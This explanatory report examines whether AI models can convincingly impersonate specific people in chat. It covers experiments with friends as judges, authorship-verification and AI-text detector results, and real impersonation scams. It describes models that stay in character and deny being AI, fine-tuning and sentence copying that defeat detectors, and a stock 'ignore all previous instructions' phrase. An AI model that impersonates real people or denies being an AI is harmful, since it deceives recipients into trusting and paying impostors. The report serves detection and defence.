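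In this game, close friends may be better both at spotting an impostor and at impersonating each other, because they know more about each other. The closest of the ten groups guessed wrong in all three of its games, while the two next closest guessed right every time. Ten groups are too few to establish that closeness has both effects.

For the second part, the researchers recruited ten pairs of friends of the man their software imitated. All 20 were men, and they had known him for two to 13 years. They knew that one player in each game would be an impostor, but not that any player would be software.

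In the first round, one friend and the software both imitated the real man, who was not in the chat. The other friend chatted with both and chose between them. The guessers chose the software in 7 of 10 games, but this result only compares the two imitations. In the last round, each friend chatted with the real man and the software together and chose the real man in 13 of 20 games.

Chance could easily have produced either result. If the guessers had tossed coins, a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 3, in either direction, would occur in 352 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten tosses (p = 0.34). The same calculation for 13 of 20 gives p = 0.26. To meet the usual standard of p below 0.05, the researchers would have needed at least 9 of 10 or 15 of 20. The all-human result, 17 of 30, does not differ significantly from chance either (p = 0.58).

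The software may still have been less convincing than the man himself. The 95 percent confidence interval for the friends' accuracy in the last round runs from 43 to 82 percent. At the low end, friends would choose the software slightly more often than the real man. At the high end, they would choose correctly about four times out of five. If the true rate is 65 percent, it would take about 85 games to have a good chance of telling it apart from a coin toss. The interval for the first round is wider, from 40 to 89 percent.

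The setup also gave each side some advantages. The real man had to answer two chats at once in the last round, which may have made him seem less like himself. But his friends had already read the software's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round imitating him.

After the games, the researchers asked the friends whether they had ever suspected that a player was an AI, and 6 of the 20 said yes. The other 14 reported no suspicion after two chats of up to ten minutes each with the AI. The number who had actually suspected an AI could be lower than 6, because being asked may have given some of them the idea. The researchers did not ask the players of the all-human games, so it is unknown how many people would say yes when no AI had taken part.

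### The three experiments side by side

| Experiment | Judges | Task | Model | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, April 2025 | 114 people who knew one of 12 impersonated people | Chat for three minutes, then decide whether the partner was the person or an AI | Llama 3.1 8B with training and memory; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt and memory | Trained model passed in 44.44%, prompted model in 25.00%, real people in 70.53% | Mostly young computer science students, who were expecting an AI |
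| Guo and colleagues, March 2026 | 7 friends and 5 strangers | Rank six replies to each of 60 questions | Five versions of Qwen2.5-7B | Friends preferred the real replies; strangers preferred a model's | One volunteer, very few judges, no conversation |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, November 2026 | 20 friends of one man | Chat with two players for up to ten minutes and pick him | Gemini 1.5 Pro with a long prompt and retrieval | Software over a friend in 7 of 10; the man over the software in 13 of 20 | Too few games; the man was one of the researchers |

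Pass rates, first places and wins are hard to compare. Brunet proposes a measure that fits any task with two possible answers:

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

A judge's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. If half of the chats are real, the judges in the Princeton experiment had an advantage of 0.26 over the best trained model and 0.46 over the best prompted one. In the Illinois experiment, the friends had an advantage of 0.30 when they compared the man with the software. In the all-human games, the advantage was 0.13. These figures are uncertain because the samples were small, but they suggest that judges facing the better imitations were closer to guessing than to always being right.

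### Cues that helped and cues that misled

Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the clues that players mentioned in the all-human games into 12 types. Most groups relied on four: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, signs that someone is conscientious, and signs that someone is outgoing. Players seldom mentioned opinions or the speed of replies. In the later games with AI, nobody who suspected an AI cited its timing. The AI took about 25 seconds to answer, close to the human median of 26.

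These systems are also best at copying style. In the last round, seven players mistook the software for the real man, and five of them said they had relied on the writing style. Style helped the judges only where the software overdid it, as with the repeated catchphrases.

The software's omissions were often more useful clues. One friend called the other players incompetent and got no reaction, which he found suspicious because the real man "would've pushed back". Another noticed a message that answered everything at once, like a closing paragraph. A third asked a question and never got a direct answer. Some of this may have come from the prompt, which told the model to stay on topic, rather than from the model itself. An operator could instruct the model to argue more.

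In the Princeton chats, the most reliable way to identify the AI was to ask about something current or local. One participant, discussing a party for a football game, asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Others asked where their partner was or what was going on there. According to Shi and colleagues, participants who asked about current events consistently identified the AI, without needing technical knowledge. The models had no information from after their training and none about the person's surroundings.

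Shared memories can work too, as the trip to New Orleans did in one of the Illinois games. But Wellyanto and colleagues banned direct questions about them, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because such questions would have made the game trivial. They therefore never tested the question Ben would probably think of first. It might protect him less than he expects, because a model with Ana's chat archive can look up the present if she ever thanked him for it in writing.

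Asking "Are you AI?" did not work in the Princeton experiment, because the models stayed in character. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They told three commercial models to play a human and asked each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

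The evidence on trick messages is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that commands meant to break a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", generally did worse than ordinary questions about current events, partly because participants used outdated commands. In Jones and Bergen's games, the people who tried such commands or typed nonsense were the most accurate, but there were few of them and they may have been better judges to begin with. Ben would also have to be quite suspicious already to send his sister such a message.

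### Whether live information removes the best cues

The question about the halftime show works only against a model that cannot look up the news, and many models now can. Ana's own assistant may also have access to her calendar and location, and a thief who controls her phone or email may be able to give a model the same information.

Jones and Bergen tested part of this question with strangers. They gave their models recent news stories and, for games among students in San Diego, the current list of psychology courses. They also told the models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With these instructions, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73 percent of five-minute games. In a later round of 15-minute games, participants picked the newer GPT-5 in 59 percent. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways to tell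 the model from the human.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish with GPT-5.2 in May 2026. They expected the model to do worse than in English, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. At the end of the games, 17 of 36 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were undecided. Judges asked about physical surroundings or looked for signs of them in 14 exchanges, and this neither helped nor hurt. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes helped slightly.

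Judging by language made the judges less accurate. In 23 exchanges, a judge named colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and only 2 of those judgements were correct. In earlier experiments of this kind, where people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the most accurate clue. The judges apparently still believed that software writes like a textbook. Ben could make the same mistake if he took a missing full stop as proof that Ana was typing.

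These results do not carry over directly to people who know each other. A stranger who asks about the weather has to accept any plausible answer. Ana's brother Ben may know which city she is in and can check whether it is raining there, so the same question can expose an impostor to him.

Jones and Bergen looked for a weaker version of this effect. The San Diego students shared a campus with the humans they were judging, while the other participants were paid workers recruited online. The students caught the models more often. They mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 69 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for the online workers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 45 percent, compared with 65 percent. But the students did better with nearly every strategy, including ones unrelated to campus life, so they may just have been better at the game. The researchers leave open how much common ground protects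 people.

None of these experiments gave a model the impersonated person's live calendar and location and then let a friend question it. Whether the friend could tell probably depends on what information the operator has. Questions about the news are probably much less useful now against any model with a search tool. Asking where Ana is should still work against a stranger with a copied account, but not against her own assistant, which may give a more exact answer than she would. The safest questions are about things that neither Ana nor the person asking ever wrote down, such as what their mother said at lunch on Sunday. Even then, an answer like "no idea lol" would be inconclusive, because Ana might say the same.

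### Older models and judges on their guard

All three experiments with people who knew the impersonated person used models far behind those of late 2026. Two used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the third used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. The 44 percent figure is better read as what a cheap model could do in 2025 than as a limit on what models can do.

A more capable model can be easier to spot, however. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 48.9 percent of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2 percent of those altered by Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model. Across both models, they recognised 43.0 percent of the altered posts, compared with 67.3 percent of the posts that people had written themselves. These readers were judging strangers, but they too mistook many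 human texts for a machine's.

What the judges expect probably matters more than the age of the models. Participants in the Princeton experiment expected an AI and those in the Illinois games expected an impostor, while Ben expects to be talking to his sister. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people in everyday conversation assume by default that others are who they claim to be, so an imitation that fools a suspicious judge should fool an unsuspecting one more easily.

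Gressel and colleagues came closest to testing unsuspecting people. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and had each chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week. The volunteers did not know that one was a trained university employee and the other was software. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The software persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent) and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The two partners recommended different apps, so the request itself may explain part of the gap. The volunteers also reported trusting the software more.

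The software made mistakes that would have alerted a suspicious judge. It forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, but volunteers accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and she believed him.

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been software, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they have a reason to. Picking the machine out of two partners is also easier than suspecting either of them unprompted. Either way, the volunteers had seen enough to tell the two apart but had no reason to try until they were told.

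These volunteers had no history with their partners, whereas Ben has known Ana for years. That gives him more to check a message against, but also more reason to trust it. If a request to borrow 400 euros until Friday appears below their last real conversation, in her usual words, he may never think to check it.

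## Whether software can tell from the writing

If Ben wanted to check, a program could compare the message with Ana's old ones far more closely than he would. Authorship verification tests whether the author of a set of known texts also wrote a questioned one. Linguists have long done this by hand in criminal cases, and programs now do much of the measuring. These programs have rejected most of the AI imitations that researchers have tried on them. However, those imitations were hundreds of words long, and nearly all came from models that had seen the person's writing only in a prompt.

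### What gave a human impostor away

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends, pretending to be her. As Zeng and Nini (2026) recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, he had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used them too.

According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Jamie's own emails had few semicolons and Debbie's had many, but the disputed emails had far more than even hers. A simple count would have suggested that Jamie didn't write them. The analysts then looked at how the semicolons were used grammatically, and found that they matched Jamie's usage. An impostor can match the number of semicolons in someone's writing without noticing how that person uses them. To make up an example, one person may put a semicolon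 between two complete sentences ("I'm fine; the food is awful") and another before an afterthought ("I'm fine; just tired").

Analysts therefore look for habits that writers are barely aware of, because an impostor is likely to miss them too. They also have to guard against their own expectations, since someone who already suspects the husband may see his habits everywhere. Grant and Grieve (2022) explain in *The Starbuck Case* that they divided the roles between them with this problem in mind.

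Linguists have compared text messages in a similar way. In *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*, Grant describes a measure of similarity that he built with two colleagues after the murder of Jenny Nicholl. Nicholl's messages differed significantly less from each other than from those of her killer, David Hodgson. The disputed messages were closer to Hodgson's. Grant's *TXT 4N6* covers another such case, in which Christopher Birks sent messages from his wife's phone to disguise when and how she had died.

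### From two texts to a score

A verification program needs the questioned text and some known texts, say a few thousand words of Ana's messages. It turns both into numbers that describe the writing, calculates how far apart they are, and compares the result with a threshold.

Some programs count features that a person could also find by hand. One method, n-gram tracing, compares the short runs of characters in two texts. In Ana's old reply "depends, is mum cooking", the first run of nine characters is "depends, " with the space, and the next is "epends, i". The more of these runs the two texts share, the more likely they are to have the same author. Two messages about football will share many runs whoever wrote them, so Zeng and Nini first masked the topic by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels. They kept the small grammatical words and the punctuation. Ana's reply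 would become something like "VERB, is NOUN VERB".

Other programs use an embedding model, as retrieval does, but one trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same person, whatever the texts are about. Most of the studies below use one called LUAR, which its developers trained on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The usual distance between two lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so identical lists have a distance of 0.

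To find a threshold, Gupta and Ishihara measured distances between Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They compared 2,144 pairs in which one person had written both reviews with 2,144 pairs by different people. The average distance was 0.1967 for the same author and 0.3713 for different authors, and a threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best. If the distance between a questioned review and the known ones is below that threshold, the program attributes them to the same author.

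The two groups overlap, because some people's reviews differ from each other more than two strangers' reviews do. A common measure of how well a test separates the groups is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores as more similar than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. LUAR reached 0.96 here, which is good, but these were long texts by people writing as themselves.

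### How strong the evidence is

A threshold gives only a yes or a no, and it treats a distance of 0.26 quite differently from one of 0.27. Forensic scientists prefer a number that expresses how strongly the evidence points either way. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, counts this shift in reasoning among three major changes in forensic science, alongside the recognition of bias and the demand that analysts validate their methods. The number is the likelihood ratio:

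likelihood ratio = p(evidence | Ana wrote the text) / p(evidence | someone else wrote it)

Suppose a program measures a distance of about 0.22 between the questioned text and Ana's messages. If 20 in 100 same-author pairs have a distance like that, but only 2 in 100 different-author pairs do, the ratio is 20/2, or 10. The evidence is ten times more likely if Ana wrote the text than if someone else did. Researchers often report the logarithm of this ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours Ana, negative when it favours someone else, and close to zero when it barely favours either.

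A ratio of 10 does not mean that Ana is ten times as likely as anyone else to be the author. That also depends on what Ben knew beforehand:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If he had thought the odds that Ana was writing were even, they are now 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. But if her phone disappeared yesterday and he had put the odds at 1 to 20, the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 2.

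The bottom half of the ratio can be wrong when the suspect is a language model, because researchers normally set up the program with texts by other people writing in their own way. A model with Ana's messages in its prompt is imitating her, so its texts may be closer to hers. If its imitations had a distance of about 0.22 in 10 cases out of 100, the correct ratio would be 20/10, or 2, and the program would be overstating the evidence for Ana five times over. Researchers have to measure how often imitations get that close.

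### Imitations made with a prompt

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text to pass as that person's. They used emails from 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages from 46 people, and tweets from 60. Their simplest prompt was a single sentence. Another had the model write detailed instructions for itself first. A third gave it the role of an expert imitator and a checklist of features such as punctuation and misspellings. For the most elaborate prompt, the model drew up three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts based on the winning plan and voted on those.

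Six verification programs then assessed the results. Three of them count features of the text, and three, including LUAR, use neural networks. The great majority of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the programs mostly rejected the imitations. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence prompt. The programs rejected the imitated tweets most strongly and the imitated emails least strongly. AdHominem, one of the neural programs, mostly gave values near zero, which are inconclusive.

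Some programs were better at rejecting the imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 percent higher for imitations than for real emails by other Enron employees. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59 percent of those real emails. It was fairly poor at telling colleagues apart, so its success with GPT-4o's imitations probably depended less on whom GPT-4o was imitating than on GPT-4o itself.

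Zeng and Nini found a likely reason in the vocabulary. One measure of vocabulary is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Ok ok see you at six, see you there" has nine words but only six different ones, so it scores 0.67. In texts of equal length, the generated ones scored higher than the real person's, and they were also less predictable and harder to compress. People repeat their favourite words and phrases. Where Ana would write "see you" twice, the model may use a different phrase the second time, so its text shares fewer runs of characters with her old messages.

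*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports a similar pattern with bloggers. A model wrote posts in the styles of 50 people, using sample posts, a written profile of the author's style, or examples of whom not to sound like. Measured with LUAR over five posts at a time, average similarity was 0.756 between real posts by the same blogger and 0.626 between posts by two different bloggers. The imitations scored only about 0.49 to 0.51 against the blogger they were meant to resemble, so they were less like that blogger than a random other blogger was.

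The prompts had an effect, because LUAR distinguished imitations of one blogger from imitations of another with an AUC of 0.918. The model varied its style for each person but kept some writing habits of its own. Part of the difference between the imitations and the real posts may come from the setup, since the bloggers wrote whatever they liked and the model worked from a short summary of each post.

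### How copying passes a style test

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models newer than GPT-4o. Each model wrote four reviews imitating each of the 100 authors, two with the plain prompt and two with the detailed one, which forbade copying, for a total of 2,400 texts. Each prompt contained three of the author's real reviews, about 2,100 words in all. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from those reviews was below 0.2648.

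| Model | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly, plain prompt | Sentences copied exactly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead came largely from this copying. Gemini also reused sentences with a word or two changed. Where one reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part."

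A copied sentence matches the author's style perfectly, including the punctuation, small words and turns of phrase, because the author wrote it. The program measures how similar two texts are, not whether the second is newly written. A separate check for copying would have caught Gemini, but it has to allow for people who repeat themselves. When the researchers compared one half of each author's real reviews with the other half, they found 58 exact matches.

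In chat, copying would be much harder to notice. If Ana has turned down invitations with "can't, working late" forty times, a forty-first looks normal. A personal model that retrieves her old messages has plenty of such phrases to reuse, and reusing them might also get it past a verification program.

The 32.5 percent is probably too high for the average person, because Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent writers among 2,144. Even within this group, the models imitated the more consistent writers better. They were not reliably better or worse at imitating unusual styles. Ana would therefore be easier to imitate if she wrote in much the same way every time, even if nobody else wrote like her.

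### Why imitations that fail the software can still fool people

In the Princeton chats, people who knew the impersonated person accepted the best prompted model as genuine in a quarter of cases and the best trained one in 44 percent. Verification programs rejected most of the imitations described above, but they had a much easier task, which may explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is length. In Sawant's study, LUAR's AUC was 0.76 with one blog post and 0.96 with five. The posts averaged about 200 words, whereas Ana's request has eight. Even in the tests on "text messages" and "tweets", Zeng and Nini joined many messages together. For the tweets, they compared 500 tokens of questioned text with 2,000 tokens of known text. About fifty messages as short as Ana's would make up 500 tokens. A program could collect evidence over a long conversation, but Ben may have sent the money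 by then.

Training probably matters too. Both forensic studies used only prompts, and Zeng and Nini left fine-tuning to future work. Two studies from the second half of 2026 come close to testing its effect, but their results suggest different conclusions.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, imitated literary authors and tested the results with six attribution programs, which pick the most likely author from a list. On a score that reflects how often the programs picked the intended author, GPT-4 with a prompt got 23.93 and a fine-tuned model got 53.39, though much of the fine-tuned model's text overlapped with the books it had trained on. The researchers' method, which makes the model rely less on an author's subject matter during training, scored 56.50 with less copying.

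This suggests that training helps a lot, but an imitation can pass an attribution test more easily than a verification test. A program that must choose from a list will name the closest author even if the match is poor, while a verification program can reject the text. Four of the six judging programs also used the researchers' own method, which may have favoured their imitations. And published literature gives a model far more of an author's style to learn from than chat does.

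Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, was less successful with one scientist's papers. He trained small models on 414 paragraphs to turn machine paraphrases back into the scientist's style. A classifier trained to distinguish the scientist's paragraphs from such paraphrases gave the models' output a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, barely above the cutoff. Measures such as sentence length and comma use hardly moved towards the scientist's habits. Yet five chatbots, asked how AI-written the texts seemed, rated them more than 20 percent lower than the paraphrases.

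In that study, training made the model sound somewhat less like a machine but not much more like the person. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar program, STAR, reject imitations partly because they sound machine-written. If so, such training might help an impersonator get past these programs more often, even if the model sounds only a little more like Ana. The best way I know to find out is to test verification programs on a model trained on a private person's chats, which none of these studies did.

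The software and the friends had different evidence. Zeng and Nini removed emojis from the messages and tweets and standardized stretched words such as "sooo", which are habits that friends look at. Differences between reviews and chat explain less. If informal writing were easier to fake, the tweets should have done better than the emails, but they did worse.

People also rarely compare texts side by side. The programs had thousands of words of known writing for comparison, while Ben relies on his memory of how Ana sounds. He could reread her old messages, but that might not help. Debbie Starbuck's family presumably had her old emails too, yet linguists were needed to work out what was wrong with the new ones. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that deceiving a person may take considerably less than getting past a verification program.

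Length and the lack of training are probably the main reasons why the programs did so well, but nobody knows how much each contributes. Neither forensic study had people judge its texts. Deliberate attacks have defeated some verification programs, so results from ordinary imitations are weak evidence of how well the programs would do against a determined opponent.

### Detectors of AI-written text

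A general AI-text detector looks for signs that a machine wrote a text, and needs neither samples of Ana's writing nor a watermark. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because models tend to produce likely ones. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes the two errors that matter. The false negative rate is the share of AI texts that a detector labels as human, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels as AI. A detector can lower one rate by raising the other, so an accuracy figure means little unless both rates are reported.

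The best commercial detectors now do well on longer texts. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on passages of about 500 words. The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed, basic prompt | AI texts missed, imitating an author | Missed imitations of bloggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
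| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 19% |

Showing the model five passages by a real author was enough to get some texts past every detector. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge, and the detectors missed about a quarter of those imitations or slightly more. Two detectors sometimes labeled a text "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting that label as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 to 6 percent.

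Messages are much shorter than 500 words. Jabarian and Imas's tests included reviews of 80 to 130 words and passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Pangram's error rates on the short texts were generally below 1 percent, while GPTZero and Originality.ai performed poorly on the very short ones. A 40-word passage is five times as long as Ana's eight-word request.

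Fine-tuning a model makes its short texts even harder to detect. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, had GPT-4o write tweets on controversial topics and mixed them with an equal number of real ones. GPTZero was right 94.5 percent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 unrelated tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4 percent, no better than chance. People were right only 61.2 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and 53.9 percent after it.

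Dawkins and colleagues also trained a detector on each model's own output, which an investigator would seldom have. Accuracy was 99.9 percent for the original GPT-4o and 71.6 percent for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning had taught the model how people tweet in general, not how any particular person does. Training on Ana's messages might hide the signs of machine writing just as well, but the researchers did not test this. Today's detectors may also do better than the 2025 version of GPTZero did.

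Ben might paste the message into a chatbot and ask. In Abbas's *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-4o read a 500-word passage and two continuations, and had to pick the continuation by the same author. It was right 68 percent of the time when GPT-4o had written the other continuation. On podcast transcripts, the closest thing to chat in the test, it was right only 33 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A simple comparison of style embeddings got all of the transcripts right. Newer models may be much better at this. The blog post *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026) mentions that the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in April 2026 that Claude could identify her from 125 words of unpublished writing. But Piper has published far more than most people, so the result may not hold for a message from someone's sister.

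Even a perfect AI detector would not tell Ben what he wants to know, because an honest message can involve AI and a thief can write without it. Jabarian and Imas point out that permitted help, such as grammar correction, can be hard to distinguish from other uses of AI.

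## Why impersonation is noticed late

A style test or an AI detector helps only once somebody suspects a message enough to use it. In the documented cases, people tended to become suspicious several messages into the conversation, or after it was over. The impersonated person usually found out from the recipients.

### One impersonation from start to finish

Suppose a thief takes over Ana's messenger account on a Monday morning and has a personal model write to Ben.

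| Stage | What Ben can see | What the platform can see | What Ana can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Her name and photo, below years of real messages | A login from a new device | That she has lost access, or nothing |
| Ordinary talk | Her usual words and plausible news | Who writes to whom and how often, if it keeps such data | Nothing |
| Request for 400 euros | The request, and perhaps an excuse not to talk by phone | On an encrypted service, not the text | Nothing |
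| Discovery | Ana's answer, once he reaches her some other way | The messages that Ben reports | Calls from worried friends |

When the thief first contacts Ben, the stolen account still has its age, contacts and history, so Ben finds none of the usual signs of a fake. The thief may also be able to read that history. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), a warning from the two US agencies, describes intelligence officers who pose as an app's support staff and ask for the key to a user's backup. With the key, they can read the account's old private and group messages. Training a personal model requires this kind of chat archive, although the agencies do not report anyone using a stolen archive for this.

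Ana may not lose access to her account. The Independent's *Hackers are hijacking WhatsApp accounts through ‘snowballing’ scam* (2025) describes a trick that gets users to link their account to the attacker's device. The attacker can then read new messages as they arrive and write to the victim's contacts. Ana's phone would keep working, so to notice the attack she would have to spot an unfamiliar entry in her list of linked devices or a message she didn't write.

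A copied account gives the recipient one more clue to the impersonation, but it gives the impersonated person none. Robert Faturechi, a reporter at the news organisation ProPublica, found out about his impostor when a Canadian military official phoned him. Somebody with a Miami number had written to the official on WhatsApp, using Faturechi's name and photo. Faturechi had to wonder whether the caller was an impostor too, and the official offered to write from his government address to settle it. Two weeks later, a Latvian businessman told Faturechi about another fake account, on Signal. None of the impostor's messages had passed through Faturechi's own accounts.

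The companies could see little more. According to Faturechi, Signal stores the phone number someone used to create an account and when they created it, but nothing about whom they write to. WhatsApp can see who is messaging whom but rarely stores that information, a spokesperson told him, and it cannot see a message's content unless a user reports the message.

The ordinary conversation that follows may contain nothing false except the name. In the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostors begin with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app, whose owner has less information about the conversation. They wait until later to ask for a money transfer, a copy of a passport, a login code or an introduction to somebody else. An impostor posing as a host at the American radio station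 KQED likewise sent a payment link for "a small logistical contribution" to the programme only late in the exchange.

The company that runs the language model may be better placed to notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI could see what the scammers had asked ChatGPT to write, which neither the recipients nor WhatsApp could. But if an operator runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no company has a record of his requests.

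The request gives Ben his first good reason for doubt. The Gleaner's *WhatsApp Web of Deception* (2026) reports on a series of takeovers in Jamaica in June 2026. In one chat, the thief asked a contact for 820 US dollars, to be repaid the next day. When the contact tried to call, nobody answered. The thief wrote, "Can't talk now. Call me later," and then claimed to be in a Zoom meeting. Faturechi's impostor also said he was not comfortable talking by phone. An impostor who can only write has to avoid calls, but people who really are in meetings have to avoid them too.

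One of the Jamaican victims discovered the takeover because friends kept calling to ask about his odd messages. The thief had reached him through the hijacked account of a man he knew. That man had discovered the problem too, but his phone company told him to wait seven days to see whether he would get his WhatsApp account back. Two police commanders had heard of similar incidents but had no formal reports yet, and the national cyber response team had seen no recent increase.

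If Ana's own assistant sent the request, she can still get into her account and the whole exchange is on her phone. But she connected the assistant so that she wouldn't have to read everything, and may not learn about the loan until Ben mentions it at Sunday lunch.

### The emails from "David Epstein"

The first of the emails that Poldrack received in October 2026 came on October 6 at 6:03 p.m. It praised his book, linked to the publisher's page and opened with "Hi, Poldrack", which he found a bit odd. He was barely suspicious and replied about an hour and a half later in case it was real.

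A second email arrived overnight, and he became fairly sure that no human was writing. He still answered in earnest, partly because he was enjoying himself. The third email came at 2:44 the next afternoon, less than 21 hours after the first, and sounded so much like AI that he contacted Epstein's office.

Poldrack also showed the exchange to the chatbot Claude, which listed further oddities. The first email read like the book's back cover and mentioned no passage the writer had reacted to. Each reply flattered him, took up his points in the order he had made them and ended with one open question. Claude also observed that the emails contained nothing that only Epstein could have written.

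Some of these clues, such as the greeting and the Gmail address, were there from the start. The repeated structure became visible only after several replies, so Poldrack had to keep replying to see it. After four emails, he had still received no request from the impostor, and he wrote back to find out what the emails were for.

Epstein's office settled the question of identity, but its answer could not show whether software had written the emails. Claude said of its own list that "none of this is proof". Poldrack was unusually well placed to notice the impersonation. He is familiar with language models, had no history with Epstein that might have made him trust the messages, and could write to an office that had already heard from other authors.

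Some people get emails from impostors and never learn what the emails are for. In *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"*, Postrel describes receiving one every other week or so, including one signed "J.K. Rowling", without being sure what the scam was. If the impostor abandons the conversation before asking for anything, the recipient can report only a strange compliment.

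### A byline in *Science* and a fake secretary of state

On June 19, 2026, the magazine *Science* published an article under the name of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist who had not written it. *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* (Cutts, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from public posts. On August 24, the impostor offered the rival magazine *Nature* another story, on a topic Williams might well have covered. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew her personally, needed several rounds of emails to realise that something was wrong. One of *Nature*'s editors then told Williams, who had known nothing about it. *Science* removed the article on September 16, 89 days after publishing it.

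For more than two months, Williams did not know that one of the world's best-known scientific magazines had published an article under her name. The impostor had also emailed scientists Williams had known for years to ask for quotes. The tone confused one of them, but according to Williams the imitation was apparently quite convincing.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that *Science* and the article's sources had communicated with the impostor only by email. The published story was accurate, so its content gave readers no reason to complain. Another magazine, *Undark*, turned down a pitch from the same impostor because the idea wasn't right for it, and its editors did not notice the scam.

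According to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025), an impostor created a Signal account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in mid-June 2025. The impostor left voice and text messages for at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The State Department warned its diplomats on July 3, two to three weeks after the account appeared. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

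In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. In December, it said the campaign had begun in 2023, so the first public warning came at least 16 months after it started.

The evidence that AI wrote the messages varies by case. OpenAI has the best evidence because it has the scammers' requests to ChatGPT, but most of the people those scammers posed as were invented. The evidence about Williams's impostor comes from Pangram, a detector that rated one email as entirely AI-generated and found signs of heavy AI use in the pitch and first draft to *Science*. Pangram does well on longer texts, but Cutts writes that there is no conclusive evidence. In the Rubio case, the State Department attributed the texts and voice messages to AI. Neither Faturechi nor the Jamaican victims reported any sign of AI.

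Well-documented account takeovers followed by AI-written replies are hard to find. Tverdov warns that they could happen, but adds that humour, mistakes about shared memories or an odd reaction to an unexpected question may still expose the impersonation. Such takeovers may be rare so far, or they may be common but difficult to prove, because a recipient sees only the text and the loss of 400 euros seldom leads to an investigation that would identify the software.

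### What the official figures count

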